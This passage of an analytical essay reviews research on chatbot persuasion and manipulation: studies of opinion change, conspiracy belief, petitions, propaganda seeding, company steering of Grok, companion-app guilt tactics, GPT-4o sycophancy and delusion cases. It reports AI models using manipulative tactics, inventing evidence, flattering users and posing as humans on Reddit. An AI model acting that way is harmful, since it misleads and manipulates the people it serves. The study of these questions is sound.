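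The researchers measured *efficacy*, meaning how often people changed their minds or acted accordingly, and *propensity*, meaning how often the model's replies contained any of eight manipulative tactics. To test behaviour, they invited people to take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned afterwards that the funds and supplements were fictitious. The table shows how many of the people who began on the other side switched to the one the chatbot or the cards favoured.

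| Subject | Chatbot told to manipulate | Chatbot given only the goal | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Compared with the cards, the chatbots did best on investments and worst on supplements. The researchers suggest that a conversation may have helped people with the technical details of investing, while the model's built-in safeguards on health may have made it stick rigidly to its script. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on supplements than on the other subjects. The supplement cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. The manipulative chatbot switched more people on supplements than on public policy, so its weak result relative to the cards was partly due to how persuasive the supplement cards were.

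Success in one domain therefore did not predict success in another, because the result depended on the model's safeguards, what people already knew and what they would otherwise have read. Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. This variation is a problem for the idea that minds have exploitable weaknesses, at least if those weaknesses are supposed to resemble software flaws. An attack on a software flaw should work on every machine that runs the same version, but nothing in these studies worked that uniformly.

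In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal, but the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

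The supplement study is the best evidence in the set for exploitable weaknesses, since the manipulative version changed the preferences of 55 per cent of people and the other version only 41 per cent. But the second version was also told not to deceive, and participants found it less knowledgeable, so the tactics may not explain the gap. DeepMind counted tactics only in the policy conversations. The change in preference also led to few purchases. About 11 per cent of people who met the manipulative chatbot gave up money for a trial of a supplement, compared with 10 per cent of those who read the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

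Two of the paper's checks bear on proposals for monitoring and testing. DeepMind used another language model to detect manipulative tactics, and it was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent of the time on hard ones. A company that scanned millions of conversations would encounter many hard ones. The researchers also had Gemini talk to simulated participants, and the share of replies with manipulative tactics rose to 64.5 per cent. Simulated users apparently bring out different behaviour from real ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them as a cheap substitute. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, go further and measure how well one model can change another's opinions. Their results are useful for protecting AI systems that read each other's output, but they are poor evidence of how AI would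 change the beliefs of a person like Ana.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger project to find which features of a chatbot make it persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by 9.4 points. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

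Conversation may not always have an advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two American studies that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Tailoring also did little in the British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and trained some of the models on details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one. The result gives some reason to doubt military writers who imagine an attacker finding each person's weak spot, though the study didn't give the models smartwatch data or months of private conversation. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. DeepMind's paper cites work by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly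 more persuasive.

*Post-training*, the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, whereas the researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6. They also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

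That procedure is the closest this research comes to a hacker probing for flaws, because it tests many messages and identifies which ones work without relying on a theory of why. But the replies it selected tended to contain more factual claims, which suggests that it increased persuasion mostly by favoring replies with more content.

The other results support the same conclusion. Each model received one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values and deep canvassing, a method in which campaigners listen closely and exchange personal experiences, both did worse than the simple instruction. Each extra claim that someone could in principle check was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for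 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion between the versions tested.

This reduced accuracy. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was only 62 per cent when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of features would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that each conversation would contain about 22 claims, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

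But falsehood doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model pushed to make more and more claims may run out of good ones.

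Hause Lin and colleagues found a similar effect among voters, in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 American election, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition voters shifted by 10 points or more in many cases, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). One participant in 25 in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported a different voting intention afterwards, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

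These chatbots also persuaded mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because people are harder to persuade when they already know the candidates well, but the experiments were not designed to test that explanation.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent, and that the effect showed no sign of fading after two months. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought such beliefs served emotional needs and could hardly be changed by evidence. The result is also hard to reconcile with treating persuasion as an attack, because the AI changed minds by answering people's own arguments with facts. Costello, Rabb and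 colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, have since applied the approach to conspiracy theories about events that are still developing.

Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In later experiments, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, had similar effects. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger and the chatbot as more collaborative than did participants who heard the case against it.

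One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation corrected the falsehoods. On average, too, the correction left participants less convinced than when they started. But it came straight away and told them that the first chatbot had misled them, and Ana's pharmacy is unlikely to send her a message like that.

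Arguing against the theory was no more persuasive on average than arguing for it, but it moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, compared with only 7 per cent for arguing in favour. The truth may therefore have an advantage among the people who change their minds most.

Some results support Steinhardt's worry that ordinary adults are vulnerable, not only children or people who are ill. Age, politics and religion made no reliable difference to how far people moved. Even in the quarter of people who were hardest to move, the estimated gap between arguing for a theory and arguing against it was 17.5 points, compared with 39.1 in the quarter who were easiest to move. People who trusted AI more were easier to move. Frequent users were harder to move, which is slightly reassuring if using AI makes people more cautious. However, everyone had chosen a theory they were undecided about. Undecided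 people ought to be open to evidence, so moving them is weaker evidence of a flaw than overturning a settled belief.

Newer models differed mainly in their willingness to argue for the conspiracy. With permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A model's refusal may be the main obstacle for a company that wants to mislead its customers, since the customers put up little resistance.

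### Contests with skilled people

If AI can exploit weaknesses that humans cannot, it should outperform even very good human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, while AI moved them by about 13. None of the human persuaders was measurably better than AI.

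The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how quickly. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was limited to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. If that lead had come from a special insight into human weakness, it should have survived these limits.

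The longest follow-ups in this line of research took place five to ten months after the conversations. Among people the researchers reached again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Most of a single conversation's effect therefore wears off. But a chatbot that someone uses every day could repeatedly renew the effect, and experiments of a few short conversations can't show whether repeated influence adds up or people grow tired of it.

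### Changing actions without changing minds

Critics of cognitive warfare object that a change of belief may never lead to action. AI can get people to act, but its effect on their actions is only loosely related to its effect on their beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two studies, those who talked to the persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that collected the most signatures.

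Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, building up from small commitments by 20.6, and combining all the methods by 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while existing supporters provided most of the signatures.

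This result is better evidence of exploitation than most of the opinion studies offer, because asking for small commitments is a familiar sales technique that works without giving anyone a new reason. But getting someone to do what she already favours is not obviously manipulation. A nurse who asks Ana what time she will take her tablets uses the same kind of method. For a threat model, the result means that a test of opinions alone could miss a chatbot that gets Ana to act on her beliefs about herbs without changing them.

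In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Paid volunteers and unwitting ones

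Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are easy, but stopping blood-pressure tablets is riskier, and no ethics committee would let researchers persuade patients to do it. Most of the other measurements are self-reported opinions. Some participants may guess what the researchers hope for and answer accordingly, although this would not easily explain effects that last for months.

The participants were also paid to pay attention. Outside a study, many people would stop reading a chatbot's long argument about rail policy. Participants in Lin's experiments also knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them more guarded than ordinary users (Nature Asia, 2025). King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in DeepMind's studies need not predict behaviour in the real world. Such studies could overstate or understate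 the effect of AI on beliefs. Paying participants to read probably exaggerates the effect of a political chatbot that people would otherwise ignore, but Ana asked her question because she wanted an answer, so she may listen more closely than any participant.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid these limits by not telling participants they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The AI posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts.

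In a draft that was never peer reviewed, the researchers reported that the AI won deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters. Comments tailored to the user did only slightly better than untailored ones, much as in the British political experiments. This was the most realistic of these experiments because the participants were real users who were unpaid and didn't know they were being studied. But the forum is for people who want to hear opposing views, users may award deltas partly out of courtesy, and most human commenters there are not trained persuaders.

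The forum's users were furious when its moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and people had discussed painful subjects with an AI posing as a person. The researchers replied that the question was important, that they had checked every comment for harm and that asking for consent would have spoiled the test. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice was not binding. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

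The security framing fits this episode well, which involved false identities, a concealed purpose and a target that had not agreed to take part. Many users felt wronged whether or not anyone had changed their mind. But people objected most to the deception about who was speaking, and a site can forbid that without judging the quality of the arguments.

### Good reasons or weak spots

Most of the evidence suggests that chatbots change opinions by supplying claims and reasons. This is a problem for treating persuasive power as the threat, because a defence that makes AI less persuasive will also block useful information. In the experiment with the slowed-down AI, the AI lost its persuasive advantage, but people's ratings of how much they had learned also fell by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. If the pharmacy's chatbot became worse at persuading, it would also become worse at explaining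 to Ana why she should keep taking her tablets.

A defence against falsehood need not weaken accurate persuasion. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it increased belief in conspiracies by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than without the instruction. This was partly because the model sometimes started gathering accurate evidence for a conspiracy and ended up arguing against it. When told to argue against conspiracies, it still reduced belief by 11 points, which was not significantly different from before.

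A defender of the security framing can reply that supplying many claims is itself a method of attack. People in the contest with debaters were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were inaccurate, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. There may also be too many claims to check, since verifying 37 of them at two minutes each would take over an hour, after a conversation that lasted 14 minutes.

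Whether that is a weakness in the mind depends on why quantity works. Perhaps each claim adds a little evidence, or a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In either case, being persuaded would be a fairly reasonable response to a source that is usually right. But people may also treat the number of arguments itself as a sign of a strong case, and that habit could be exploited. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. An experiment that gave some people three strong arguments and others twenty weak ones would help.

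People do not accept everything a chatbot tells them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. But the chatbot in that experiment was meant to correct misconceptions about economics and had instructions not to deceive, so distrusting it mostly kept people from correcting their mistakes.

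Selective truth is the hardest case for a rule against falsehood. In the first three conspiracy experiments, arguing for the theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, because a model can choose suggestive facts and leave out the context. Instructions to be truthful may also fail where a model's knowledge is patchy, and in Lin's experiments the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The pharmacy's chatbot could truthfully tell Ana that the herb has a long history of use, that some people feel better on it and that her tablets can cause tiredness. She also needs to know how the herb and the tablets compare at preventing strokes. A rule that required the chatbot to tell her would make it more informative, whether or not it changed how persuasive the chatbot was.

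## What deployed systems show about who does the influencing

In most persuasion experiments, researchers decide what the chatbot will argue for. When a chatbot misleads someone in ordinary use, an investigator first has to find out whether anyone intended it. The known cases fit the three versions of Ana's story fairly well: an outsider plants content on the web, a company steers its own chatbot, or a chatbot agrees too readily. The number of known cases is a poor guide to how common each version is, because governments, security firms and fact-checkers employ people to look for hostile outsiders, and far fewer people look for the other two.

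Influence through a chatbot can happen in four steps: someone tries to spread a claim, the chatbot repeats it, users read it, and some of them believe it. Most investigations establish only the first step or the first two.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The accusation was false, and the video was probably AI-generated. The man whose name it used said he was not the person in it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). More than 850,000 people saw the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a group tied to Russia that specialises in fake whistleblowers.

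The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

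That is plausible, but the 850,000 views were of the video, and the only known chatbot answers are those NewsGuard prompted. We don't know how many Texans asked a chatbot the question or what they believed afterwards. Brandt also thinks it's unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. The group may have benefited from a *data void*, a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist, as often happens on the first day of a story. She wants chatbots to warn users when information is thin. Such warnings would help just as much with a rumour spread in good faith, so the best defence against this attack doesn't depend on identifying an attacker.

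Talarico had already faced misleading AI content from within the United States. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes AI-generated advertisements by a conservative nonprofit group that skewed his words and positions. Either campaign could leave a voter with a false belief about him. Security analysts have reason to treat the two differently, since a Russian group hiding behind a fake student is harder to hold to account than an American organisation, but this is a difference in who was speaking rather than in how the voter's judgment was affected.

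### How much seeded material gets through

The closest real example of the seeded web is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of them in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Because few people read them, some researchers concluded that they were meant for machines. These researchers use the term *LLM grooming* for filling the web with false claims so that language models absorb them in training or find them in searches. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Axios first reported the result in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

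Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. From Manchester and Bern, they gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, repeating each prompt several times. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it as support. Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched a Pravda story and that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite such sites mainly because they find nothing better. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and counting some answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

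Their criticism of the one-third figure is persuasive, but thirteen prompts on a single day in April 2025 can't settle the general question. Grooming and data voids are also largely compatible explanations. A supplement maker who invents a benefit for an obscure herb will be the only source on that benefit, so seeding should work best in such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void deliberately. The audit shows that a flood of articles has little effect on subjects that reliable sources already cover. Ana's question falls in between, because there is plenty of good information about blood-pressure tablets but perhaps very little about the herb.

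NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search results, which neither earlier audit had done. Reporters and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the search results. A search counted as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them, and Microsoft Bing's summaries did particularly badly.

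For someone worried about foreign influence, it therefore matters which product people give up when they turn to AI. Replacing a page of links with a chatbot seems to have helped slightly, while adding a summary above the links made things worse. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. That is a fair objection to any audit built from known falsehoods, because such audits measure how chatbots respond to questions about propaganda but not how often people ask them.

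Publishing corrections does not always stop models from repeating false claims. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models did so both before and after it published corrections. Some answers are also hard to score. Meta AI told NPR's testers that a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The magazine had not reported this, and the chatbot mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

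### Propaganda that may not have aimed at chatbots

State media can shape a model without anyone planning it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in a large open collection of training text matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers then gave an open model extra training on such state material. With as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time.

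Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. In 75 per cent of comparisons, blinded human judges rated the answer to a question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the answer to the same question in English. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of places with less press freedom. The researchers explain in Good Authority that none of their studies could prove the claim alone, since companies don't disclose their training data. The retraining experiment is the strongest evidence because it isolates a cause, though it measures a change in the model and not in the people who read its answers.

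Chinese newspapers were presumably written for Chinese readers, and much of this material would have existed without chatbots. The state intended to control what people read, and the models learned from the result, so it is hard to say whether Beijing counts as an attacker. A threat model limited to actors who want to mislead the chatbot's users could easily omit this influence, although its effect may be broader than the Pravda network's.

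Defenders can still act on the material without establishing anyone's motives. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model built to serve European languages more equally, whose developers remove the Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), which concerns AI services that inform voters before a referendum, recommends that operators log and audit the sources a service cites and show them to users. Blocking a list of known sites takes less work than auditing sources, but it misses sites that nobody has listed yet.

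### What developers see of influence operations

OpenAI's threat reports cover a different use of chatbots, in which people use them as office tools for campaigns they run elsewhere. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under the names of invented journalists. OpenAI rated the Russian operation five and the Iranian one four on the six-point scale it had used for the Burke Institute campaign. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, these were the first operations OpenAI had reported as high-impact.

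Yet AI-written propaganda was a fairly small part of the Russian operation. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them generating campaign material (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). They ran a supposed research centre whose local staff apparently did not know they worked for Russians. Much of what the centre published was the staff's own research (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). Content checks would have found little wrong with this honest work, so finding the operation meant looking at who controlled the centre.

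*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators told their bosses that news outlets had picked up their false stories. The operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since they depended on their bosses' approval, and their claims resemble the campaign boasts that Lahmann distrusts. Internal reports like these are therefore better evidence of what operators tried than of what they achieved. A published article is easier to confirm, but it shows only that an editor accepted it.

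Other operations have had little visible success. In June 2026, OpenAI described accounts probably based in China that posed as Americans opposed to data centres. CyberScoop found little evidence that anyone outside the campaigns' own networks paid attention, and noted that OpenAI is not neutral on the subject because it wants to build data centres. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes engagement more to the popularity of the accounts that posted than to AI-generated content. One operation also approached people privately, but OpenAI said it had too little evidence to assess that part. Public posts may look more important than they are because they are easy to count.

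*Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) tries to show what generative AI has changed across whole campaigns. It compares 1,063 tweets from the 2016 American election with 132,923 from 2024, taken from about seven hours around a presidential debate in each year. The share of original posts rose from 59 to 93 per cent. Wording also varied much more within groups of posts on the same subject. The average Jaccard score, which is the number of words two posts share divided by the number of different words they contain between them, fell from 0.99 to 0.27. Cho and Yoon think this pattern fits AI-written propaganda, but they say they have not shown that AI caused it.

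The comparison has a deeper problem, which is that the 2016 tweets came from accounts Twitter had attributed to a Russian operation, whereas the 2024 tweets came from a general collection about the election. The study may therefore mostly compare Russian trolls with the public. One large group of the 2024 posts was about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, and an example in it carries the hashtag of an Australian television news programme. Thousands of people reacting to the same news at once, in their own words, will look coordinated to anyone who starts by assuming an operation. Critics of cognitive warfare fear this kind of error, although this instance is small and harmless.

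### When the company does the steering

Clear cases of a company steering its chatbot's political answers are rare, and the best-known ones involve Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and the company began publishing its system prompts.

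By xAI's account, both incidents were closer to an insider attack than to a company policy. Security engineers have good tools against insider attacks, such as requiring a second person to approve changes and recording who made them. Those tools would not have helped if the company's owner had wanted the instruction, because nobody would have broken a rule. Publishing the prompts lets users see the instruction in either case, but a company can also steer a model through training, which leaves no written instruction for users to find.

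People noticed both changes because they were clumsy. A chatbot that answers a question about baseball with a speech about South Africa attracts attention, but one that mentions a favoured supplement slightly too often would not. The small number of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that steering is rare. No one measured whether Grok's users changed their minds.

Some commercial influence aims to take up people's time rather than change their opinions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a Harvard Business School study, examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. More than a third of the chatbots' replies used a tactic such as making users feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral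 farewell, mainly through curiosity and anger. One of the six apps used none of these tactics, so they are avoidable. The study does not establish that managers asked for them, and a model trained on what keeps users talking might have learned them on its own.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how easily commercial pressure can cause harm that nobody intended. The update made the model flatter users and endorse poor decisions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the formal tests and a trial with users looked good, and none of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy.

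### Delusions with no attacker

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. According to an August 2025 *New York Times* report, he spent about 300 hours talking to it over the next three weeks and became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He finally described his discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

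Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcript with classifiers that OpenAI had helped to develop. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, more than 85 per cent showed unwavering agreement. OpenAI could apparently have detected this pattern with tools it already had. As with Ana's agreeable chatbot, nobody stood to gain from the user's belief.

Brooks is among several users or relatives who have sued OpenAI. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued the company, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A complaint is one side's account,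 and plaintiffs choose the worst conversations they can find. Where a complaint quotes a transcript, it can be good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but it is much weaker evidence of why someone became ill.

Cause is hard to establish even with a complete transcript. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep less and talk more, to a chatbot or anyone else, so a long conversation could be a symptom as well as a cause. Brooks's repeated requests for reassurance are useful because they show when he doubted and how the chatbot answered each time, but nobody can rerun those three weeks with a less agreeable model. Most cases without a transcript, a worried family or a lawyer never become public, and someone who still holds a delusion has no reason to report it.

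### Counting conversations

Large samples of ordinary conversations avoid the bias towards dramatic cases. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues from Anthropic and the University of Toronto used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude without people reading them individually. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning a risk that a conversation would distort someone's view of reality or value judgments, or lead her to act against her own values. They found severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorting value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for leading someone to act against her values in about 1 in 6,000. Milder forms were much more common.

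In the worst examples, Claude acted more like an agreeable chatbot than an attacker. It agreed with users' theories that others were persecuting them, passed firm judgment on partners it knew only from the user's description, and wrote entire personal messages that people seemed to send unchanged. Users usually asked for this help and accepted it with little resistance. They also rated conversations with disempowerment potential more highly than others, and this same preference encourages sycophancy in training.

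These rates measure risk in conversations, not harm to people, and they depend heavily on the classifier. If it wrongly flagged just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of a rate of 1 in 1,300. The researchers checked its judgments against people's, which makes the rates more credible. They also found that disempowerment potential had grown over time, but could not tell whether the model, the users or the subjects people raised had changed.

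In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The company warned that small differences in how it measures such rare events could change the numbers substantially.

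The figures show how many people a bad answer could reach, but not how many people ChatGPT made ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users with psychosis. If ChatGPT worsened the condition of only 1 in 100 of the 560,000, that would still be 5,600 people in a week, and the figures could not distinguish them from the people it helped.

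### Intruders, defects and side effects

Security methods are best suited to outside attackers. Investigators traced the Talarico video to a group with a history and found the Russian research centre by following its controllers, and ordinary quality tests would probably have missed both. The agreeable chatbot looks more like a defective product or a drug with side effects. A defective product calls for tests before sale and a recall if it fails, which is roughly how OpenAI handled the GPT-4o update once it noticed the problem. For a drug, regulators also collect reports of suspected harm after sale, look for patterns among patients and ask which groups face the highest risk, without first having to find someone who caused the harm deliberately.

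A security engineer could object that this defines the profession too narrowly. Engineers plan for accidents, but they also remove insecure designs before anyone exploits them. For example, some programming languages prevent a class of memory errors, whether an attacker or an ordinary bug would trigger them. On this view, excessive agreement is an insecure design, and a company should fix it without waiting for an attacker. Excessive agreement might even help an attacker, since a chatbot that readily accepts a user's mistake will also accept one the user picked up from a hostile website.

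That is a good reason for security teams to take sycophancy seriously, but it doesn't settle how much priority sycophancy should get. Engineers often rank a flaw by how easily someone could exploit it and what the attacker would gain. By that standard, a chatbot that encourages a lonely man's theory about his neighbours ranks low, because no one gains anything. Ranking flaws as a public-health problem, by how many people they harm and how badly, might put this one well above the Pravda network.

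Estimating that harm requires a comparison group, and the companies are best placed to supply one. They often release an update to some users before others, much as researchers assign volunteers to different chatbots. If people who received a more flattering model then had more conversations with signs of delusion than people who kept the old one, the update would be the likely cause. This comparison would still miss Ana if she stopped taking her tablets and never mentioned them to the chatbot again.

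## Experiments on whether protective measures work

When a company withdraws a bad update, it protects every user, including those who never noticed a problem. Most of the defences researchers have tested work on individual users instead, by teaching them to spot manipulation, warning them that it may be coming, or correcting a falsehood after they have read it. For Ana, that might mean a lesson on checking medical claims, a label on the chatbot or a fact-check about herbs.

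Such a defence can aim to protect Ana's boundaries or, as Allred and colleagues prefer, the accuracy of her judgments, and the aim determines what counts as success. A warning that makes her doubt everything protects her boundaries but not her accuracy, which requires discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

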